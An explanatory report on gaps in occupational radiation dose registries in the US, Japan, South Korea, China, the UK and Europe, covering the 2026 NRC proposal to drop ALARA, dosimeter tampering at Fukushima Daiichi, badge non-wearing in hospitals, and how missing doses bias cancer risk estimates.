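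None of the options for expanding the rule has taken effect. In March 2026 the NRC listed the same seven categories and confirmed that Agreement States still don't have to adopt the reporting requirement. The number of radiography licensees in its annual figures has fallen from 62 to 51 since 2011. When another state signs an agreement, radiography firms that move to a state licence no longer have to report, so the gap can widen even if the reporting rule doesn't change.

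### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest revision of its radiation rules since 1991. It was responding to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The order also set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. That expansion would probably mean more plant maintenance and more welds to inspect, and so more work for people who move between sites.

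The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the 5 rem annual limit. Licensees would instead follow a "graded approach", in which their duties depend on a worker's expected dose. They would still have to train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and monitor the doses of those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem. To go above 5 rem, a licensee would need to use one of two special procedures, one of them new.

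The NRC accepts that ALARA has generally led to low doses, but argues that over time licensees have gone beyond what is reasonable and spent money reducing risks that are already minimal. It also considers the principle too subjective, which makes enforcement inconsistent. With fixed thresholds, licensees would know exactly when they have to act. The agency estimates that the whole package would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, and would save the agency and the Agreement States about another $950,000.

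For doses below the limit, the NRC's planned guidance would let a licensee compare the cost of a protective measure with the dose it avoids. One acceptable value would be $5,200 per person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars. If a radiography firm has 20 workers who each receive 0.5 rem a year, their combined dose is 10 person-rem. Equipment that halved it would avoid 5 person-rem a year, so the firm could justify refusing the equipment if it cost more than $26,000 a year.

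One argument against the change is that the American limit is high by international standards, and ALARA gives licensees a legal reason to stay well below it. Lewis and colleagues note that 2 rem is a common administrative control level, which licensees use both to avoid approaching the 5 rem limit and to follow ALARA. Without the ALARA requirement, a firm under commercial pressure would have less reason to keep such a level. The NRC responds that the graded approach preserves ALARA's original intent. But training and monitoring don't reduce a dose by themselves, and a firm could decline further protection if a cost comparison didn't justify it.

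The NRC's criticism of the linear no-threshold model is also in some tension with its $5,200 figure. The NRC says the model overstates the risk of small doses, but it calculates the figure by multiplying the value of a statistical life by a fixed cancer risk per rem. Like the linear model, this treats a rem spread over a hundred people as just as harmful as a rem received by one person. The NRC could defend the figure as a convenient and cautious estimate, but its replacement for ALARA would still rely on the model.

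### Fewer reports and a longer limit

The proposal would also introduce a reporting threshold for the results of required monitoring. The executive summary does not specify its level, but the 2024 data show how much the level would matter. The table is based on the assumption that the threshold would apply separately to each licensee's annual record for a worker.

| Assumed threshold | Reactor records left | Radiography records left |
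|---|---|---|
| none (measurable doses only) | 52,082 | 2,746 |
| 0.1 rem | 14,419 | 1,929 |
| 0.5 rem | 1,158 | 957 |

The losses would be greatest among reactor workers, the group that REIRS now covers best. Their individual records are often small because contractors divide the year among several plants. In 2024, 69 percent of transient workers' measurable records were below 0.1 rem, but only 48 percent of the workers had a yearly total that low. A contractor who received 0.09 rem at each of eight plants would have a total of 0.72 rem, but with a threshold of 0.1 rem, REIRS might receive none of the eight records. Applying the threshold to each worker's yearly total would work better, but licensees would first have to find out what the other licensees had measured.

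Another new provision, the "planned occupational dose limit extension", would let a worker exceed certain annual limits if the licensee took specified steps and the worker's dose stayed within a multi-year limit. Old records would become more important, because checking a multi-year limit would require the worker's doses from every employer in the years it covers. American licensees now have to check earlier years only before planned special exposures.

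Suppose the limit were 25 rem over five years. A radiographer who received 4.5 rem a year at four successive firms would have a total of 18 rem and could receive 7 rem in the fifth year. If the fifth firm had only the most recent employer's record, it would calculate that 20.5 rem remained and might plan for 8 rem that year, which would bring the total to 26 rem. If all four previous firms held Agreement State licences, the missing 13.5 rem might not be in REIRS either.

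The proposal would also replace the reporting criteria for unplanned breaches with a five-year dose assessment. Currently, a licensee that discovers a dose above 5 rem must notify the NRC within 24 hours and send a written report within 30 days. Under the proposal, the outcome of a case like the Texas radiographer's could depend on doses from the four earlier years as well as the 5.713 rem in the current one.

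None of the proposal's nine major provisions would require Agreement State licensees to report to REIRS. States would have to adopt any parts of the new rules that the NRC considered necessary for compatibility. A state could therefore be checking radiographers' doses against a multi-year limit while its licensees still did not have to report those doses to the national registry.

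## Workers who cross between sectors, registries and countries

In the United States, the national registry doesn't include most radiographers' doses because states, not the NRC, license their employers. Japan, South Korea, China and the United Kingdom also have national registries, but the gaps in those countries are mostly between industries. A worker who moves from a nuclear plant to a hospital, or from an X-ray room to a nuclear medicine department, may start a new file or have none.

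### Japan's registration centre

Japan originally meant to register every radiation worker. *職業被ばくの線量登録管理制度に関する検討結果* (2022), a report on dose registration by the Japanese occupational exposure research network 職業被ばくの最適化推進ネットワーク, describes how that plan narrowed. The government's Science and Technology Agency began studying the idea in 1969. Workplaces ranged from nuclear power stations to sites whose only radiation source was sealed inside a measuring instrument, and officials came to doubt that one system could suit them all. Meanwhile, radiation control at nuclear plants had become controversial in parliament and the press. The agency therefore started with the large nuclear sites, and a central registration centre opened in November 1977 at the Radiation Effects Association, a foundation.

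*Life-style and Other Characteristics of Radiation Workers at Nuclear Facilities in Japan* (Murata, Miyake and colleagues, 2007) dates the centre to 1978 and reports that it registered the doses of about 60,000 workers a year and held records going back to 1957. The centre left out roughly 360 people at university research reactors.

The centre has since added schemes for other work, each with its own procedure.

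| Scheme | Since | How doses reach the centre | Passbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | 1977 | online, once a year | yes |
| Other sites that use radioactive materials | 1984 | on paper or electronic media, once a year | no |
| Fukushima clean-up: special decontamination areas and waste disposal | 2014 | online, every three months | yes |
| Fukushima clean-up: other areas | 2014 | on paper or electronic media, after the job ends | no |

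Suppose a radiographer at an inspection firm receives 14 mSv from pipeline work between April and September, then joins a maintenance crew at a nuclear plant in October. If the inspection firm belongs to the 1984 scheme, it sends its doses to the centre once a year and keeps no passbook. The plant will need a passbook for the radiographer, but the 14 mSv will be in it only if somebody gets the figure from the inspection firm. Otherwise the plant could underestimate the radiographer's dose, even though both employers take part in schemes at the same centre.

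Many employers take part in none of the schemes. The agency invited universities and hospitals to join in 1984, but they declined because of the cost, and the scheme began with some corporations and industrial inspection firms. ATOMICA (2012), a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, estimated that about half of all radiation workers worked for employers not covered by the two laws on which the nuclear and radioactive-materials schemes are based.

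Hospitals are by far the largest gap. In their proposal for a single national registry, *放射線作業者の被ばく線量の一元管理（線量国家登録）に関する提案*, Sugai and Kusama (2024) counted about 660,000 monitored workers in the 2021 financial year, 397,135 of them in general medicine. The true number of people is probably lower, because Japan's dosimetry companies don't match names with one another and some people are counted twice.

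### Doctors with several hospitals

Most hospital workers receive very little radiation, but the network reported that 20 to 30 percent of monitored medical workers have a detectable dose, and that several hundred a year receive more than 20 mSv. Japan's limits are 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv over five, so these people can lawfully continue working, but somebody has to track their five-year total.

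Compiling a doctor's doses across employers is difficult in Japan, because doctors there often change hospitals every few years during their first decade of practice, and many take extra shifts elsewhere. A doctor's main hospital may supply a radiation badge, but the others rarely do. Some large hospitals have begun asking a new doctor's last employer about past doses, but getting figures from earlier employers is harder.

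The network surveyed doctors who had done radiological work in the past year. Of the 215 doctors in the results, 22 percent had done such work at more than one site within a year, and 43 percent within five years. Three-quarters had a single dosimeter, and 12 percent had none. Among those who knew they had received a detectable dose, only 30 percent knew how large it was. An online survey of this size gives only rough national percentages, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to a few unusual careers.

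When records are poor, a doctor's current hospital may also have to handle a compensation claim for a skin or eye injury, even though the doctor received most of the dose at a previous hospital. The doctor may fail to get compensation because nobody can document the dose.

### South Korea and China

A South Korean worker can change registries by moving to another department of the same hospital. Lee, Preston and colleagues (2019) explain in *Thyroid cancer risks among medical radiation workers in South Korea, 1996–2015* that the disease control agency has run a national registry of diagnostic radiology workers since 1996. The registry leaves out staff in nuclear medicine, who handle radioactive drugs, and in radiotherapy, because they come under the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission.

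Suppose a radiologic technologist receives 12 mSv in the X-ray department and then 10 mSv in nuclear medicine. Unless the two authorities combined their records, the disease control agency's file would stop at 12 mSv and look the same as the file of someone who had left radiation work. Of the 94,396 diagnostic workers who enrolled between 1996 and 2011, 13,439 had worked for less than a year. Many of them probably left radiation work, but the registry's end dates alone can't show how many moved to a department under the other regulator.

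Workers' personal identification numbers are a good key for joining South Korea's files. Lee and colleagues used them to link workers to the national cancer registry. If the nuclear regulator holds the same numbers, the remaining obstacles are legal and administrative.

China also built a system for its nuclear industry first. *Individual Monitoring and Occupational Dose Record Management in China* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2016) dates the nuclear industry's dose management centre to 1985. The centre operates under the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation and collects data from nuclear power plants. The health ministry tried for years to build something similar for medicine and other industries. In 2004 a visiting IAEA team advised China to rebuild its reporting system completely and set up a central database. The ministry launched the China Register of Radiation Workers in November 2009.

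By 2014 the register held two million records for 330,000 workers. Monitoring services across the country upload each worker's quarterly and annual doses with a unique identification number. Wang and colleagues do not describe any routine exchange between the register and the nuclear industry's centre, though they put nuclear workers at only about a tenth of the country's 350,000 radiation workers. Aircrew did not count as radiation workers, despite estimated doses of 1.5 to 1.9 mSv a year.

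The Chinese register had trouble identifying employers as well as workers. When a small firm changed its name, the system could treat it as several different firms. A worker's doses would still be added together if the worker's identification number was right, but anyone investigating a high dose might have to work out which of the recorded firms still existed. Some totals were too high because monitoring services uploaded unusually high readings as final before anyone had checked them.

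### The two British registries

The United Kingdom has two national databases of radiation workers, which are easy to confuse because the same organisation once ran both. HSE (1998) described the Central Index of Dose Information (CIDI) as its national database, operated under contract by the National Radiological Protection Board. The Board had also set up the National Registry for Radiation Workers, the health study that now belongs to the UK Health Security Agency.

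CIDI is for regulation. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, it began in 1986, and its main purpose is to keep a continuous lifetime record for classified workers. HSE can also use it to count breaches of dose limits. HSE found 11 cases above the old annual limit of 50 mSv between 1986 and 1999, and one above the new limit of 20 mSv in 2000 and 2001 combined.

A site manager can't use CIDI to check a contractor's dose history on arrival. *Radiation Exposure* (2019), a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament, explains that dosimetry services submit doses once a year and that only three people at HSE can open the database. A dosimetry service can't search it either, but can ask HSE for a worker's history, for example when a classified worker changes employer. HSE considers each request individually. British sites rely on the radiation passbook for quick checks.

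In 2015 CIDI covered about 25,500 classified workers, three-quarters of them in the nuclear sector, according to HSE's *Occupational exposure to ionising radiation*. The rest included people from medicine, industrial inspection, mining and research. CIDI therefore covers several sectors, but it leaves out unclassified workers, whose employers expect them to receive lower doses.

The Health Research Authority's *National Registry for Radiation Workers (NRRW)* classes the registry as a research database. Its largest group of workers comes from the Ministry of Defence, followed by former sites of British Nuclear Fuels, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and nuclear power stations. *National registry for radiation workers* notes that the registry includes nobody from health care.

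Workers who move are also a problem for research. In the early nuclear industry most people had a single radiation job, but UKHSA's *NRRW* (2026) reports that more workers now have several, either with site operators or through contractors. If some of their doses are missing, the study's estimates of cancer risk will be biased. UKHSA therefore tries to keep collecting a worker's doses after a move, but it can do so only if the next site also takes part, so it loses track of a nuclear worker who becomes a hospital radiographer.

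### A survey of British surgeons

British hospital doctors can fall outside both databases and the passbook system. Orthopaedic surgeons use live X-ray images to position screws and plates, but few are likely to reach the 6 mSv a year at which an employer must classify a worker, so CIDI won't usually include them. Someone with a contract of employment at each workplace is not an outside worker under HSE's *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording*, last updated in February 2026, so a resident doctor (one still in training) who has a contract with each hospital wouldn't get a passbook even if classified. Hospitals that employ the doctor at the same time should base classification on the combined dose, but they can do this only if they have measured it.

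*A survey of UK standards of radiation protection amongst orthopaedic surgeons* (Ninkovic-Hall, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) covered 28 consultants and 79 resident doctors. Only 32 percent of consultants and 6 percent of residents reported having a dosimeter. Among those who travelled to other sites, 40 percent of consultants and 57 percent of residents had no dosimeter dedicated to that work. Ninkovic-Hall and colleagues note that hospitals may decide from a local risk assessment that staff expected to receive less than 1 mSv a year don't need a dosimeter.

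They also write that the country has no standard way to reconcile the doses of staff who rotate between NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They base this on earlier guidance on staff with several employers, not on the survey answers. In the survey, 80 percent of residents and 63 percent of consultants wanted a national registry of annual doses, while 83 percent of residents and 63 percent of consultants wanted one of lifetime doses.

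These percentages are weak evidence about surgeons in general. The respondents made up about 5.3 percent of the country's orthopaedic residents and 0.4 percent of its consultants, and the 63 percent figure for consultants represents fewer than 20 people. The researchers recruited through social media and regional training groups, so surgeons who already worried about radiation may have been more likely to answer. The survey didn't record where people worked, so several respondents could have come from the same hospital.

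The doses also seem to be low. Ninkovic-Hall and colleagues cite a range of 0.5 to 3.5 mSv a year for orthopaedic surgeons, well below the 20 mSv limit, so a registry would rarely find a surgeon who had exceeded it. Its main benefit would be a lifetime record, and perhaps some pressure on hospitals to hand out badges, since it can't add up doses that nobody has measured. For residents, the researchers suggest a single personal dosimeter that moves with the doctor from trust to trust. A consultant with one permanent post could rely on the hospital's own monitoring.

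Some surgeons might fear that a registry would lead to data leaks or to punitive "league tables" of doctors' doses. The researchers propose anonymous or pseudonymous records. Only pseudonymous records would let the registry warn a doctor who was close to a limit, because someone would need to trace the record to that doctor.

France has included hospital staff in its national registry, SISERI. According to *Cohort profile*, a paper about French medical workers, suppliers of dose data regularly send results to SISERI over a secure connection, in a set format. The workers wear their badges for a month or a quarter, depending on how much radiation they are likely to receive. *Cohort profile* gives a recording threshold of 0.05 mSv, so SISERI can record doses well below the British level for classification.

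### Who reports and who can look

| Registry | Who submits doses | Whom it covers | How it identifies a worker | Who can see a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, nuclear scheme | site operators, yearly | nearly all workers at nuclear sites, except university reactors | central registration number | workers on request; sites mainly use the passbook |
| South Korea, disease control agency | designated monitoring centres, quarterly | diagnostic radiology staff | personal identification number | the agency; researchers with approval |
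| China, health ministry (as of 2016) | monitoring services | workers whose monitoring services upload to it | unique identification number | 180 monitoring services and 32 supervision departments have access |
| UK, CIDI | approved dosimetry services, yearly | classified workers in all sectors | details from the dosimetry service's records | three HSE staff; dosimetry services may ask for a history |
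| UK, National Registry for Radiation Workers | participating employers | mainly defence and nuclear workers, none in health care | National Health number, or its Scottish equivalent | the study team |

None of the five registries lets a site manager look up a visiting worker directly. Canada's comes closest, because workers can download their own dose histories from its portal and show them to an employer.

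### Crossing a border

A national registry that covered every sector would still miss doses received abroad unless someone reported them. Suppose a contractor receives 9 mSv in France, 8 mSv in Germany and 6 mSv in Britain in the same year, wearing a badge from a different local firm in each country. Each national record may show only part of the 23 mSv total.

The contractor's main protection is the radiation passbook. The EU's 1990 Outside Workers Directive required workers who crossed borders to carry an individual document until a uniform European system, such as a computer network, was set up. The 2013 directive that replaced it lets each member state choose between a central national network and individual documents for outside workers, but it doesn't create a European database of personal doses. Any exchange of dose records between countries therefore depends on passbooks or on requests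 between employers and national authorities.

HERCA, an association of European radiation protection authorities, has drawn up a model European passbook. A common layout would help where a French booklet lacks the medical details a British site needs. It wouldn't help registries identify workers, because a registry that files people under another country's number can't look them up by a German SSR number. The IAEA's advice to have an up-to-date record ready before work starts applies here too.

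Dose limits also differ between countries. An American contractor could lawfully receive 30 mSv in the United States between January and June, then take a job in Belgium with no room left under the EU's usual limit of 20 mSv a year. The Belgian site would notice this only if it knew the American dose, and American workers don't normally have a passbook.

### International statistics can't enforce a limit

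Two international databases let plants and firms compare their workers' doses with those of others doing the same kind of job, but they don't solve the problem of tracking workers who move between countries. ISOE, the Information System on Occupational Exposure, collects figures from nuclear power plants around the world and is jointly sponsored by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA. The IAEA's ISEMIR does similar work for medicine, industry and research, including industrial radiography. For example, if replacing valves at one plant gives workers twice the usual dose, the plant has good reason to find out why.

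The pooled figures are anonymous, so nobody can use them to work out one person's total. Suppose two plants each report that 50 contractors received an average of 12 mSv during an outage. The reports would be the same whether the plants used 100 different people, who might all have stayed within 20 mSv, or the same 50 people, who would have averaged 24 mSv across both jobs.

### What full coverage would cost

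Japan has the most detailed recent estimates of what a registry for all sectors would cost. Sugai and Kusama put the running cost at about 500 yen per worker a year (a little over $3 at the exchange rate of the time), or 330 million yen a year for 660,000 workers. Building the system would take about three years and cost another 450 million yen. A hospital with 200 badge wearers would pay around 100,000 yen a year if it covered the running cost for its own staff.

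These sums are modest because the plan reuses existing data. Each hospital or firm would register its workers, the registry would give them numbers and match their records, and the dosimetry companies would send in the doses. Sugai and Kusama propose the Radiation Effects Association as the operator, since it already runs the existing schemes. They also want a new law. Japanese employers must measure doses, keep records and find out about past exposure, but no law requires them to register doses centrally.

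An earlier attempt shows why a low price may not be enough. In 2010 the Science Council of Japan, an official body representing the country's scientists, recommended a registry for all radiation workers. According to the network's report, the attempt failed partly because specialists designed an ideal system without involving enough of the people who would have to run or pay for it. Employers saw little benefit in paying to register workers whose doses were mostly too low to detect. The government replied that checking past doses was the employer's job, and that the nuclear industry had shown it could organise this without public money.

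The nuclear industry had a stronger reason than hospitals to pay for a registry. *Experience and Perspective on Radiation Dose Registry in Japan* notes that the industry's contract workers move frequently from site to site. Plant operators and construction companies jointly fund the registry. A hospital that employs mostly permanent staff benefits less, and would take on extra administrative work while many hospitals are still trying to get doctors to wear badges. The Science Council of Japan has since drawn attention to this poor compliance in medicine and to the high doses that some physicians receive.

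The government's argument is weaker for hospitals than for nuclear plants. A hospital can ask a doctor's previous employers for records, but only if it knows who they were. The dosimetry companies hold most of the readings electronically, but privacy rules prevent them from sharing a worker's data with one another. Without a central body that has the worker's consent, or a legal duty to collect the data, nobody can combine the readings.

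The network considered four ways forward:

- a state registry for all workers
- a registry for all workers, run by employers
- an employer-run registry only for people who work at several sites or receive more than a certain dose
- separate schemes for each sector

The third option would avoid the expense of storing hundreds of thousands of zeros, but it would be hard to apply because an employer may not know that a worker has a second job. The network chose the fourth option as the most realistic, with hospitals as the priority. All sectors would use the same worker numbers and dose definitions, so that a later government could merge the schemes.

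There was also disagreement about which number should identify workers. The network preferred the nuclear scheme's registration number to "My Number", Japan's general identity number, because so many people would have to handle My Number that leaks would be a serious risk. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *主なステークホルダー会合での報告*, slides that summarise meetings with interested groups, records the opposite view from one meeting, that the registry should use My Number because workers may lose track of a registration number. Another comment was that an organisation keeping lifetime doses must be certain to last at least 50 years. The planners agreed with these ideals but feared that such demanding conditions would stop the project before it started.

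For universities, where most doses are undetectable, the network proposed a cheaper alternative to a registry. Each university would convert its records to a common file format and send them to a worker's next institution over the existing academic computer network. This would replace a lot of paperwork, but the sender would still have to know where the worker was going.

Both the network's hospital scheme and Sugai and Kusama's national registry would receive doses only once a year. A doctor who changed hospitals in October would arrive before the registry had any of that year's doses. The network expects hospitals to check recent readings on their dosimetry company's website, but the new hospital would not find the doctor's earlier readings there if the previous hospital used a different company.

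## Hidden and missing doses, and their effect on cancer studies

Even a registry that covered every sector and every country would hold only the doses that dosimeters had measured. Some workers leave their dosimeters in a drawer, and a few people have deliberately shielded the devices from radiation. The worker's recorded total is then too low, but the file looks normal. The low total can hide a breach of the dose limit and, decades later, mislead researchers who use the files to estimate how much cancer radiation causes.

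### Who gains from a low reading

A worker who reaches the dose limit has to stop, and the contractor has to find a replacement. This rule slowed the flow of workers to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami wrecked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012). A foreman at the plant told his crew that their 50 mSv for the year could run out in three or four months. "You can no longer make a living when the dose runs out," he said.

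A worker whose recorded dose is falsely low can keep earning but receives more radiation. The contractor keeps an experienced crew and bears none of the health risk.

The pressure to hide doses depends on what other work is available. *The results of the survey on the conduct of radiation exposure dose* (Japanese Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2012) reports officials' interviews with contractors at the plant. General construction firms often let their workers receive up to 40 mSv a year, because a scaffolder or crane driver who reached that level could return to ordinary building sites. Nuclear maintenance firms had few jobs outside nuclear plants. Most of the country's reactors were shut down at the time, and some employers feared that skilled workers would never come back if laid off.

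### The lead covers at Fukushima Daiichi

In late November 2011 a foreman from Build-Up, a construction company, inspected an area near the damaged reactors where his crew was about to insulate the hoses of a system that treated radioactive water. His dosimeter alarm went off, and he decided that the crew should shield their dosimeters.

Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant* reports that on 30 November, about half the team cut pieces from a lead sheet and hammered them into covers for the front, sides and bottom of their alarm dosimeters. The next day the foreman told the crew to collect their dosimeters at the plant as usual, then board a company vehicle. There they were to tear open their protective suits out of sight, fit the covers and tape the suits shut.

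Three workers refused, and the foreman sent them back to their lodgings. They argued with him the next night, and one of them recorded the conversation. He told them he had faked his own readings before. The three quit and went home.

The scheme became public in July 2012, more than seven months later, after workers described it to the newspaper and one handed over the recording. No instrument or routine check had exposed it. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hired one of its group companies, Tokyo Energy and Systems, which had subcontracted part of the job to Build-Up. Tokyo Energy and Systems told TEPCO of its suspicions on 19 July.

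Build-Up's president said that nine people had worked for about three hours with covered dosimeters. TEPCO's *Results of investigation on inappropriate APD usage during restoration work* (2012) found that five of the nine had used the covers, only on 1 December, and had thrown them away the next day. In a test, the 3-millimetre lead reduced readings by about 30 percent, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*. At that reduction, a dosimeter would show a 2 mSv dose as 1.4 mSv.

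If TEPCO's account is complete, the crew hid very little dose. TEPCO searched for similar cases partly by sending a questionnaire to its own employees and to contractors' team leaders. None reported tampering, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a supervisor had organised the scheme at Build-Up.

The two companies corrected the dose records of the five workers. TEPCO barred those responsible from radiation work at its sites and suspended similar contracts with Tokyo Energy and Systems while it checked the new precautions. The investigation found that eight of the 12 workers on the job had come from firms without a licence to supply temporary staff. For work in high radiation, TEPCO introduced protective suits with a transparent chest panel so that anyone could see the dosimeter. The suits were for jobs with a dosimeter alarm level of 3 mSv or more (TEPCO, *Evaluation results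 of the countermeasures for increasing APD visibility from the outside*, 2012).

Doses also went missing at the plant without any tampering. The Lincoln Daily News reported that, according to officials, TEPCO had made several workers share one dosimeter early in the crisis and had continued after it had enough for everyone. In August 2012, during the lead-cover investigation, an employee of another subcontractor worked at the plant without a personal dosimeter.

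### Checks that can find a false reading

Workers at Fukushima Daiichi carried two devices. The alarm dosimeter measured the dose from each job, and a "glass badge" recorded the total dose, usually over a month. If somebody covers only the alarm dosimeter, its total for the month should differ from the badge's. The labour ministry had TEPCO search its records from November 2011 to June 2012 for such differences and for other suspicious readings. Government officials, not TEPCO, then interviewed workers and contractors.

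| Check | What it flagged | What the officials found |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm dosimeter against glass badge, for monthly doses of 5 mSv or more | 34 of 1,813 pairs differed by 25 percent or more | typing errors, badges worn outside work, devices worn in different positions; some gaps unexplained |
| Alarm dosimeter against co-workers on the same job | 22 workers with 0.4 mSv or less while others received at least 1 mSv | they had been indoors, behind shielding or waiting for their turn |
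| Zero reading after an hour or more | 181 readings | work outside the plant, or cancelled jobs |
| Dose against the plan for the job | 16,862 of 17,148 readings were less than half the planned dose | the plans had been far too high |

The officials found no further tampering. Comparing readings with the plan didn't help, because it flagged 98 percent of them. Comparing the paired dosimeters with each other flagged far fewer, and most of those differences had innocent explanations. One worker had worn the glass badge while commuting in a contaminated car. Others probably got higher readings on the alarm dosimeter because they wore it on the right side of the chest and worked right-handed near the source.

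The ministry recommended investigating any gap of more than 20 percent, about twice the standard deviation of the ratio between the two devices. This would catch someone who covered an alarm dosimeter every day, but probably not someone who did it once. Suppose a worker receives 10 mSv in a month, including 2 mSv on the one day he puts a lead cover over his alarm dosimeter. If the dosimeter misses 30 percent of that day's dose, it shows 9.4 mSv for the month, 6 percent less than the 10 mSv on the glass badge. If the worker covered both devices, there might be no gap.

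Comparing co-workers' readings should be better at finding a single day's tampering, but only if some of the crew are honest. Workers at Build-Up thought the foreman wanted everyone to cover their dosimeters so that the readings wouldn't vary much. The three who refused never entered the work area, so they provided no accurate readings for comparison.

Everyday practices made the checks harder. Many contractors sent one person to collect alarm dosimeters for a whole group, which made it less certain who wore which. Some kept a separate ledger for each worker, which made it hard to notice when one crew member's dose was much lower than the rest. Many let workers take their glass badges home. The ministry told TEPCO and the contractors to issue alarm dosimeters individually, keep the badges at work, and ask what a worker had been doing whenever their reading was far below the rest of the group's.

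### Badges left off in South Korean hospitals

These checks assume that people wear their dosimeters. Many hospital staff who work beside live X-ray images don't, at least not all the time.

Ko and colleagues matched 56 South Korean radiologists to the national registry to check the doses it recorded. In 2017 they sent each radiologist a second badge to wear for a month and texted them weekly reminders. They projected the month's reading to a full quarter and compared it with the registry's figure for that quarter.

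| How often the radiologist usually wore the official badge | People | Mean dose on the study's badge (mSv per quarter) | Mean dose in the registry (mSv per quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75 percent of the time | 37 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Less often | 19 | 2.52 | 0.13 |
| All | 56 | 1.48 | 0.50 |

For regular wearers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The irregular wearers received the most radiation but had the lowest doses on file. Ko and colleagues suggest that doctors may accept radiation as part of the job and worry about being kept away from procedures if their dose gets too high.

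The highest projected dose was 15.07 mSv in a quarter, a rate of about 60 mSv a year, which is above the international single-year limit of 50 mSv. The sample was small, and one busy month can exaggerate a projection like this. Still, a registry is supposed to identify people like this radiologist, and it can't do that if they leave their badges in the changing room.

For *Underestimation of Radiation Doses by Compliance of Wearing Dosimeters*, a larger study, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2022) used a survey instead of measuring doses again. In 2021 they asked 989 doctors, nurses and technologists how often they wore their badges, and linked the answers to registry doses. Only 52.7 percent of respondents, and 44.5 percent of doctors, said they always wore the badge, while 16.7 percent of all respondents said they wore it less than a quarter of the time.

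The researchers then adjusted the recorded doses for how often people wore the badge. They left the dose unchanged for people who always wore it, and multiplied it by 1.15, 2 or 8 for the three groups who wore it less. The average dose rose by 89 percent, from 0.95 to 1.79 mSv a year.

That estimate depends heavily on the factor of 8, which assumes that the people who wore the badge least wore it for an eighth of their working time. This group accounts for about 86 percent of the increase. If they wore it for a fifth of the time, the factor would be 5 and the average would rise by only about 56 percent. The method also assumes that people received radiation at the same rate with and without the badge. The survey is good evidence that the registry's doses are too low, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

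### How missing dose distorts the risk of cancer

Researchers usually express the cancer risk from radiation as an excess relative risk per sievert. In the simplest model, a worker's cancer rate, compared with that of a similar worker who received no dose, is

$$RR = 1 + \beta D$$

where D is the dose in sieverts and β is the excess relative risk per sievert. The researchers know how many workers died of cancer, look up their doses and estimate β.

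Suppose workers who received 100 mSv (0.1 Sv) die of cancer 5 percent more often than workers who received nothing. The true β is 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.5 per sievert. If the registry recorded only half of each dose, the researchers would see the same extra deaths at 50 mSv and calculate 0.05 ÷ 0.05, or 1 per sievert, which makes the radiation appear twice as dangerous as it is. In general, if the registry captures a fraction f of everyone's dose, the estimate becomes β/f.

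Ko and colleagues cite simulations from Canada and the United States that suggest the effect on risk estimates is modest when the only missing doses are those too small for a badge to detect. In those simulations, the estimated risk was 6 to 20 percent too high.

Missing doses can also make radiation look less harmful if some people's records miss more than others'. The irregular badge wearers in Ko and colleagues' study had high real doses and low recorded ones. In a cancer study, their extra cancers would appear among the people with the lowest recorded doses. Random errors in dose also usually make radiation look less harmful.

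A registry can also distort the result by losing workers who received no dose, because researchers need them for comparison. Suppose 400 of 10,000 workers with zero dose die of cancer, as do 42 of 1,000 workers with 100 mSv. The rates are 4 and 4.2 percent, so β is again 0.5 per sievert. If the registry has no record of 4,000 of the zero-dose workers, including 190 of the 400 who died, the death rate among the remaining 6,000 is 3.5 percent. The exposed workers' rate is 20 percent higher than that, so β rises to 2 per sievert. If the missing workers had died at the same rate as the other zero-dose workers, their absence would only have made the estimate less precise.

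### Canada's part in the 15-country study

In 2005 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a study of nuclear workers from 15 countries, which found a statistically significant rise in cancer deaths with dose. The estimated excess relative risk for all cancers except leukaemia was 0.97 per sievert, so a career total of 100 mSv would raise a worker's risk of dying from these cancers by about 10 percent. For solid cancers, the estimate was well above the one for atomic bomb survivors, who had received their radiation all at once.

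The result depended heavily on Canada. Canadian workers accounted for only about 4 percent of the deaths, but without them the estimate fell by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. No other country had a significant increase on its own. Canada's doses came from the National Dose Registry, and the country's nuclear regulator paid for an investigation of the records. *A reanalysis of cancer mortality in Canadian nuclear workers (1956-1994)* (Zablotska, Lane and Thompson, 2014) reported the findings.

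| Group | Cancer deaths | Excess relative risk per sievert | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 countries | 5,024 | 0.97 | 0.27 to 1.80 (90%) |
| 15 countries without Canada | 4,820 | 0.58 | −0.10 to 1.39 (90%) |
| Canada in the 15-country study | 204 | 6.65 | 2.56 to 13.00 (90%) |
| Canada, corrected records | 437 | 1.77 | −0.42 to 5.30 (95%) |
| Early AECL workers only | 113 | 7.87 | 1.88 to 19.5 (95%) |
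| All other Canadian workers | 324 | −1.20 | below −1.47 to 2.39 (95%) |

(The first three rows cover all cancers except leukaemia, and the others cover solid cancers.)

Part of the difference came from who was in the Canadian sample. The 15-country study left out Ontario Hydro, the largest Canadian employer, because data on many workers' socioeconomic status were missing. That gave more weight to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which ran the country's nuclear research laboratories.

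The investigators then compared AECL's staff lists with the registry. AECL had not reported zero doses for 5,336 workers between 1956 and 1970, and the investigators restored those doses. Another 2,871 people on the staff lists had no match in the registry, although some had worked at AECL for as long as 15 years. Zablotska and colleagues think these people probably had only zero doses too.

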